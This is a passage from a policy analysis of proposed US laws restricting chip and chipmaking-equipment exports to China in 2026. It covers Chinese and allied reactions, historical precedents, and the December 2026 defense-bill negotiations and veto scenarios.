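China's commerce ministry warned in April that the bill would seriously disrupt international trade and that Beijing would take "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. In May, on the morning Trump arrived in Beijing to meet Xi Jinping, the foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far (The Next Web, *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*). After news in July that senators planned to attach the bill to the defense bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington said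 that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served no one's interest (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). None of these statements named a specific countermeasure.

China's most powerful countermeasure is probably a limit on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and optics. China refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. It suspended the rule the next month as part of its trade truce with Washington. The rule worked much like the American de minimis threshold, so Beijing could defend its return as equal treatment. ChinaTalk wrote that China might restrict rare earths even if the MATCH Act came from Congress rather than Trump.

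China could also punish the toolmakers directly. Under decrees it adopted in 2026, foreign companies risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+. ASML, which has a large staff in China, could face those penalties if it stopped servicing SMIC's machines to comply with American law.

For now, China has a reason not to retaliate against ASML and Tokyo Electron, because its fabs still need their machines. It could therefore target other industries first. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Carmakers soon ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order that November. If the MATCH Act ended most of ASML's sales to China, Beijing would have less reason to spare the company.

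Some supporters hope China will retaliate less against a law that Congress forces on the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that in talks with China he finds it useful to "refer things to the Hill". The White House has reportedly told European officials, similarly, that the MATCH Act is Congress's doing.

ChinaTalk cites the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, in which Congress denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union, as a case where blaming Congress limited the backlash. Blaming Congress may have protected the relationship between the two leaders, but Moscow still retaliated against the amendment by rejecting its trade agreement with the United States in January 1975.

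### The 1982 pipeline dispute and the limits of allied resistance

The best-known precedent for allied resistance is the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline, in which Western European governments defied American sanctions. The Reagan administration imposed the sanctions after Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, and extended them in June 1982 to European firms using American technology. In September, a court in The Hague rejected the American claim of jurisdiction and ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver equipment for the pipeline. The administration barred several European firms from receiving American goods, but lifted the sanctions in November 1982.

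Supporters of the MATCH Act can reply that this time the bill follows years of negotiation. ChinaTalk also argues that the Dutch and Japanese governments have already accepted some American jurisdiction by letting Washington use the foreign direct product rule to stop banned machines from reaching China through other countries.

That concession is real but limited. The December 2024 rules exempted exports shipped from the Netherlands and Japan. After Washington required licenses for some of ASML's older immersion machines, the Dutch government introduced its own license requirement in September 2024, which returned the decisions to The Hague. Both cases suggest that allies will tolerate American rules more readily when they keep control at home, and the MATCH Act would take away much of that control.

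The Dutch government also rejects the view that the bill, unlike the pipeline sanctions, threatens only company profits, and describes the bill as a matter of national security. ChinaTalk more persuasively points out that allies have put up with worse, including American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO, though each new dispute leaves them less willing to help with the next.

Most European governments see Russia as a more urgent threat than China, so they have less reason than Washington to give up sales in order to slow Chinese chipmaking. But they also need American weapons and intelligence to support Ukraine and defend themselves, which makes them reluctant to start a trade fight over ASML.

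Europe fared much worse in a later dispute than it had over the pipeline. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU used its blocking statute to forbid European companies to comply. The French oil company Total and other large firms left Iran anyway, because they could not risk losing access to American banks and customers. ASML depends on American lasers and customers, so it would find an American ban at least as hard to defy.

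## December 2026: bargaining over the final defense bill

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, endorsed including the MATCH Act and the two AI chip bills in the final defense bill. Within days, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said the MATCH Act might have to wait until 2027. By December 8, negotiators did not appear to have published a final text, and neither chamber was known to have voted on one. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still showed H.R. 8800, the version the House passed in July.

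### Why Scott's consent mattered

In most recent years, leaders of the two armed services committees have settled the defense bill in private talks, and each chamber has then voted on the agreed text with little or no chance to amend it. The negotiators usually accept a provision from another committee's area only if that committee's leaders agree. The Banking Committee handles export controls in the Senate, so Scott could probably have kept all three bills out.

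Senators had put the bills in their proposed package in July, but Scott's statement was the first sign that he supported them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills, which then needed only Scott's approval. Faisal writes for a small Pakistani technology site and draws on Bloomberg's reporting, so the details of the deal are less certain than Scott's endorsement.

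Scott was vaguer four days later, when he told Fox News that three major bills could accompany the next legislation signed into law, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

Jim Banks, the sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, sounded more confident. On December 5 he said the measures were "baked into" the Senate's defense bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He added that over 60 percent of Americans opposed sending China the best American chips. The survey he cited found that 57 percent favored strict limits on such sales and 36 percent opposed them. A higher figure, 64 percent, came from a question about the main goal of semiconductor trade policy. Neither question was about chipmaking machines.

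### The reported terms

Faisal's report suggests that the negotiators had changed all three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would still ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Banks's summary in July had not mentioned this power. The act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department require inventory monitoring instead of location tracking.

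The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days, as in the Senate bill, rather than the 240 days in the later House texts. Its servicing rule would be looser than in either bill as introduced, because ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so.

The effect of that change would depend on how officials had to review applications. The introduced bills also relied on licenses, but they amounted to a ban because they required officials to refuse every application. If officials still had to presume refusal, the new wording would allow only occasional exceptions. If they judged each application on its merits, ASML could keep much of its Chinese service revenue, and Chinese fabs could keep their 300 or so immersion machines in good repair. The bill would then mainly limit China's purchases of new machines.

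The concession would not settle the Dutch government's complaint about jurisdiction, because ASML would still have to ask the US government for permission to repair a Dutch-made machine in Shanghai.

### Huang's testimony on export controls

Jensen Huang answered House members' questions behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He testified publicly before the Banking Committee two days later, shortly after Scott endorsed the bills.

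Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls but conceded that smuggling was too complex for any company to stop alone. In his written statement, he called for industry and government to work together on it and said Nvidia would comply with whatever policy the government set. This made it harder for Nvidia to oppose the Chip Security Act. The company had already announced on November 30 that foreign customers who rent out AI computing power would have to use its tracking software.

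Huang also wrote that America should always get the most advanced chips first. The GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill by Banks, had much the same aim, but Nvidia successfully lobbied to have it removed from the 2025 defense bill. Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the act and asked whether he now supported it.

Nvidia has more room to compromise on China than it did a year ago. It has stopped shipping H200 chips there and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although sales of less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion in its last reported quarter.

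The hearing gave senators little new evidence about chipmaking machines. Pete Ricketts, who sponsors the MATCH Act in the Senate, questioned Huang's credibility and urged the committee to subpoena Nvidia's directors. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on December 17. Lutnick could say more about the MATCH Act, because his department would have to enforce it, but Congress may have voted on the defense bill by then.

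### Gallego's doubts and the European lobbying

Gallego considers the MATCH Act too broad and wants changes before it passes, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), which relays a Politico report. If negotiators cannot make the changes in time, he said, Congress may take up the bill in 2027. He still expects enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

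The report does not say which provisions Gallego would change. The Senate bill's clause on business partners is an obvious candidate because it could cut off factories in friendly countries. He might also want to exempt machines that fabs use only for older chips.

Gallego does not chair a committee and cannot remove a provision alone, but his doubts carry some weight because Democrats have pushed hardest for the three bills, and the defense bill needs Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate. His doubts are compatible with Scott's endorsement, since a chairman can agree to include a bill while negotiators are still arguing over its wording.

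Dutch Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma planned to be in Washington on December 9 and 10 to lobby against the bill, traveling from a trade mission to the United Arab Emirates. He had been trying to get the whole bill removed. Gallego's comments suggested that Sjoerdsma might at least get a narrower text or a delay.

A delay would let ASML keep selling for longer, but it would also be risky for the Dutch government. Schumer, a cosponsor of the Senate bill, will control the Senate's schedule from January, and a bill that Congress narrows in December could harm ASML less than one it passes next year.

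EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič's objection is harder to meet with a few amendments. He argued on November 30 that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on one another. Negotiators could shorten the list of machines or allow more time, but the United States would still apply its own rules to allies that did not comply. Satisfying him would mean making those rules depend on allied consent, and the bill would then require officials to do little more than continue the talks that its sponsors say have failed.

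The Senate bill offers a partial compromise because officials would first have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with the country concerned. Sjoerdsma would have more time to negotiate, but still under a threat.

### Why the chip bills could pass without the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act is the only one of the three bills aimed mainly at foreign companies, and it has drawn the strongest opposition from allied governments. The other two apply mostly to American chip designers and their customers, so senators can vote for them to be tough on China without starting a dispute with the Netherlands.

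The chip bills would also require less of the administration than the MATCH Act. Officials already ban exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would largely keep that ban in place. The MATCH Act would require a new policy on chipmaking machines, a technical review of the whole industry and difficult talks with several governments.

The Chip Security Act has also had broader support than the MATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March, according to Roll Call, and approved the MATCH Act 36 to 8 in April. Huang's admission about smuggling then gave senators a direct reason to pass the Chip Security Act.

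Industry groups also oppose the Chip Security Act. In a September 3 letter, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, joined other groups in arguing that the act would make foreign customers distrust American products and that the MATCH Act would undermine diplomacy. In a November column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress not to use the defense bill to harm the AI chip industry.

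If the reported terms are accurate, negotiators seem more likely to narrow the MATCH Act than to drop it, because they would have had little reason to soften the servicing rule in a bill they meant to discard. The sponsors have compromised before, dropping the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools in April after industry pushback. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* called that change somewhat cosmetic because existing controls already kept those tools from Chinese chipmakers.

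The only numerical forecast from early December came from Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI. On December 3, he put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). This does not settle whether the MATCH Act would pass, because his forecast would also be right if the two chip bills passed without it.

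### The White House's position

The White House had not publicly supported any of the three bills by December 8. In April it raised concerns about new limits on chipmaking tools. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, Schumer accused Trump of negotiating away export controls. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". That claim is hard to reconcile with the decision to allow H200 sales, or with the lack of any substantive update to the controls on chipmaking tools.

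Officials have also disagreed among themselves. According to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, Trump approved action in May, in August and on November 5 against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, but Lutnick stalled each time. Lutnick reportedly warned that the action would "start a trade war with China". The account relies on six unnamed sources. A Commerce spokesperson denied the account's claim that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick, and did not immediately comment on the rest.

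If the account is right, it supports the case for putting deadlines in law, since even the president's decisions did not produce new controls. It also suggests a weakness in the MATCH Act, which would have the same department write the rules and judge whether allies had complied.

In mid-November, the administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to the latest chips. On November 19, the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that BIS had approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. That was about a quarter of what the two chipmakers had requested, and the approved chips may not have shipped. Bessent said the next day that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

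On December 6, incoming press secretary Mike Waltz said that sending advanced technology to China was "banned by law" and that Trump's policies were "absolutely sound", as quoted in Prokerala's *Incoming White House press secretary says China chip exports 'banned by law'*. His first claim is too broad, because the administration licenses some advanced chips for China. It could also loosen the rules on the best chips without asking Congress, which the AI OVERWATCH Act is meant to prevent for 18 months.

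### What a veto or a signature would cost Trump

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign a defense bill with almost anything in it, because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. This is broadly right, although the bill only authorizes spending and Congress provides the money in separate laws. A veto would put at risk the record $1.15 trillion that the House version authorizes (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), but it would not cut off the armed forces' funds.

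If Trump vetoed the bill, he would also have to explain why he had blocked limits on China weeks after defending Huang. That would be easier if he objected to the MATCH Act's effect on allies and did not criticize the chip bills. House Republicans also attached a voter eligibility measure that Trump has long wanted, and if the final bill kept it, a veto would block that too.

Congress could override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, as it did with the defense bill in January 2021, but only if the bill reached the president early enough. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill after receiving it. If Congress sent him the bill on December 18, he could wait until December 30 to veto it, leaving four days for an override. If the bill reached him on December 23 or later, the ten days would run past the end of this Congress, and he could kill it by not signing it.

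Signing the bill would also have drawbacks for Trump. China has promised "necessary measures" to protect its companies, and new Chinese limits on rare earths would hurt American manufacturers. The EU has threatened countermeasures against the rules, which Trump would have to enforce.

The White House could avoid the political difficulty of a veto by persuading congressional leaders to remove the MATCH Act before the vote. Trump would then not have to reject a defense bill, and he might not have to explain himself publicly. The White House backed Nvidia's successful effort to have the GAIN AI Act removed this way in 2025.

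### Whether a law would give the president cover

ChinaTalk argues that a law could help Trump in talks with Beijing by letting him say that Congress had tied his hands. Bessent spoke of referring Chinese complaints "to the Hill" when he thanked lawmakers for the COINS Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese technology. Congress passed that act as part of the 2025 defense bill.

The older precedent, the Jackson-Vanik amendment, gave the Ford administration incomplete political cover, since Moscow still rejected the trade agreement with the United States. It also left the president more flexibility than the MATCH Act would. The amendment applied to communist countries that restricted emigration, so the Soviet government could gain relief by letting people leave, and the president could waive the trade restrictions. Presidents did so for China every year from 1980 until Congress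 gave it permanent normal trade terms. The MATCH Act gives China no way to get the controls lifted, and the waivers in the published texts only delay the deadline.

After President Carter recognized Beijing, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which committed the United States to making defensive weapons available to Taiwan. ChinaTalk writes that this excluded arms sales from negotiation and set a minimum for later talks. That minimum was weaker than ChinaTalk suggests, because the act did not fix the amount of weapons. In 1982 the Reagan administration told Beijing that it intended to reduce the sales gradually.

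The MATCH Act could work in much the same way. Trump could not formally offer to end the controls, but his officials could approve more servicing licenses or accept weak Dutch rules. ChinaTalk expects the administration to look for ways like these to make deals.

Trump can convincingly blame Congress only if Beijing believes he could not have stopped the law. His party controls both chambers until January, and Chinese officials know the White House helped remove the GAIN AI Act, so they could reasonably treat his signature as a choice. An override of his veto would be more convincing, but also a serious defeat for him.

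### The lost bargaining chip

If Congress wrote export controls into law, a president could lose the power to suspend them in trade negotiations. In the truce of November 2025, Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, and Beijing suspended its rule on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths. Trump could make that trade because BIS had written the American rule and could suspend it, whereas he could not have suspended a law on his own.

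The MATCH Act would prevent a similar trade involving chipmaking machines. The administration also could no longer threaten tighter controls to win concessions, since Beijing would already face them.

Warren and Schumer see this as a benefit. At their September press conference, Warren said Congress should set AI export policy through legislation rather than leave it to talks involving Chinese leaders and technology executives. Relaxing controls on machines in exchange for a temporary Chinese concession would also be a bad trade, because a fab that buys immersion machines during a one-year truce can use them for many years afterward.

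The loss of bargaining power would be greatest in an emergency. If Beijing cut off rare earths and American factories began to close, a president might want to trade some access to chipmaking machines for quick relief. He could still bargain with tariffs, sales of less advanced AI chips and restrictions on individual companies. The House texts would limit the loss by expiring after five years, but the Senate bill has no expiry date.

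### If negotiators leave the bill out

This Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies. A reintroduced bill would get a new number and start over in the House and Senate committees, and the April committee vote would no longer count. Schumer and Andy Kim, two of the Senate bill's original sponsors, have terms that run beyond 2027 and could reintroduce it.

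Sponsors would then have time to fix the drafting errors and take evidence from toolmakers and allied governments. Senate leaders would probably be friendlier, but a separate bill would still normally need 60 votes in that chamber. Trump could also veto it without blocking a defense bill.

Waiting for the next defense bill would delay the controls by about a year. If Trump signed that bill on December 20, 2027, a 150-day deadline would fall on May 18, 2028. Chinese fabs could buy about 90 more immersion machines in the extra year if they kept buying at their 2024 rate. BIS could prevent that with its existing powers, or the Dutch government could restrict the machines itself.

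If the two bills grouped with the MATCH Act became law in December, the MATCH Act would also have to advance without them. Members who mainly wanted to respond to the Nvidia scandal would already have done so, and the bill's supporters would have to win votes by arguing for export controls on chipmaking machines.
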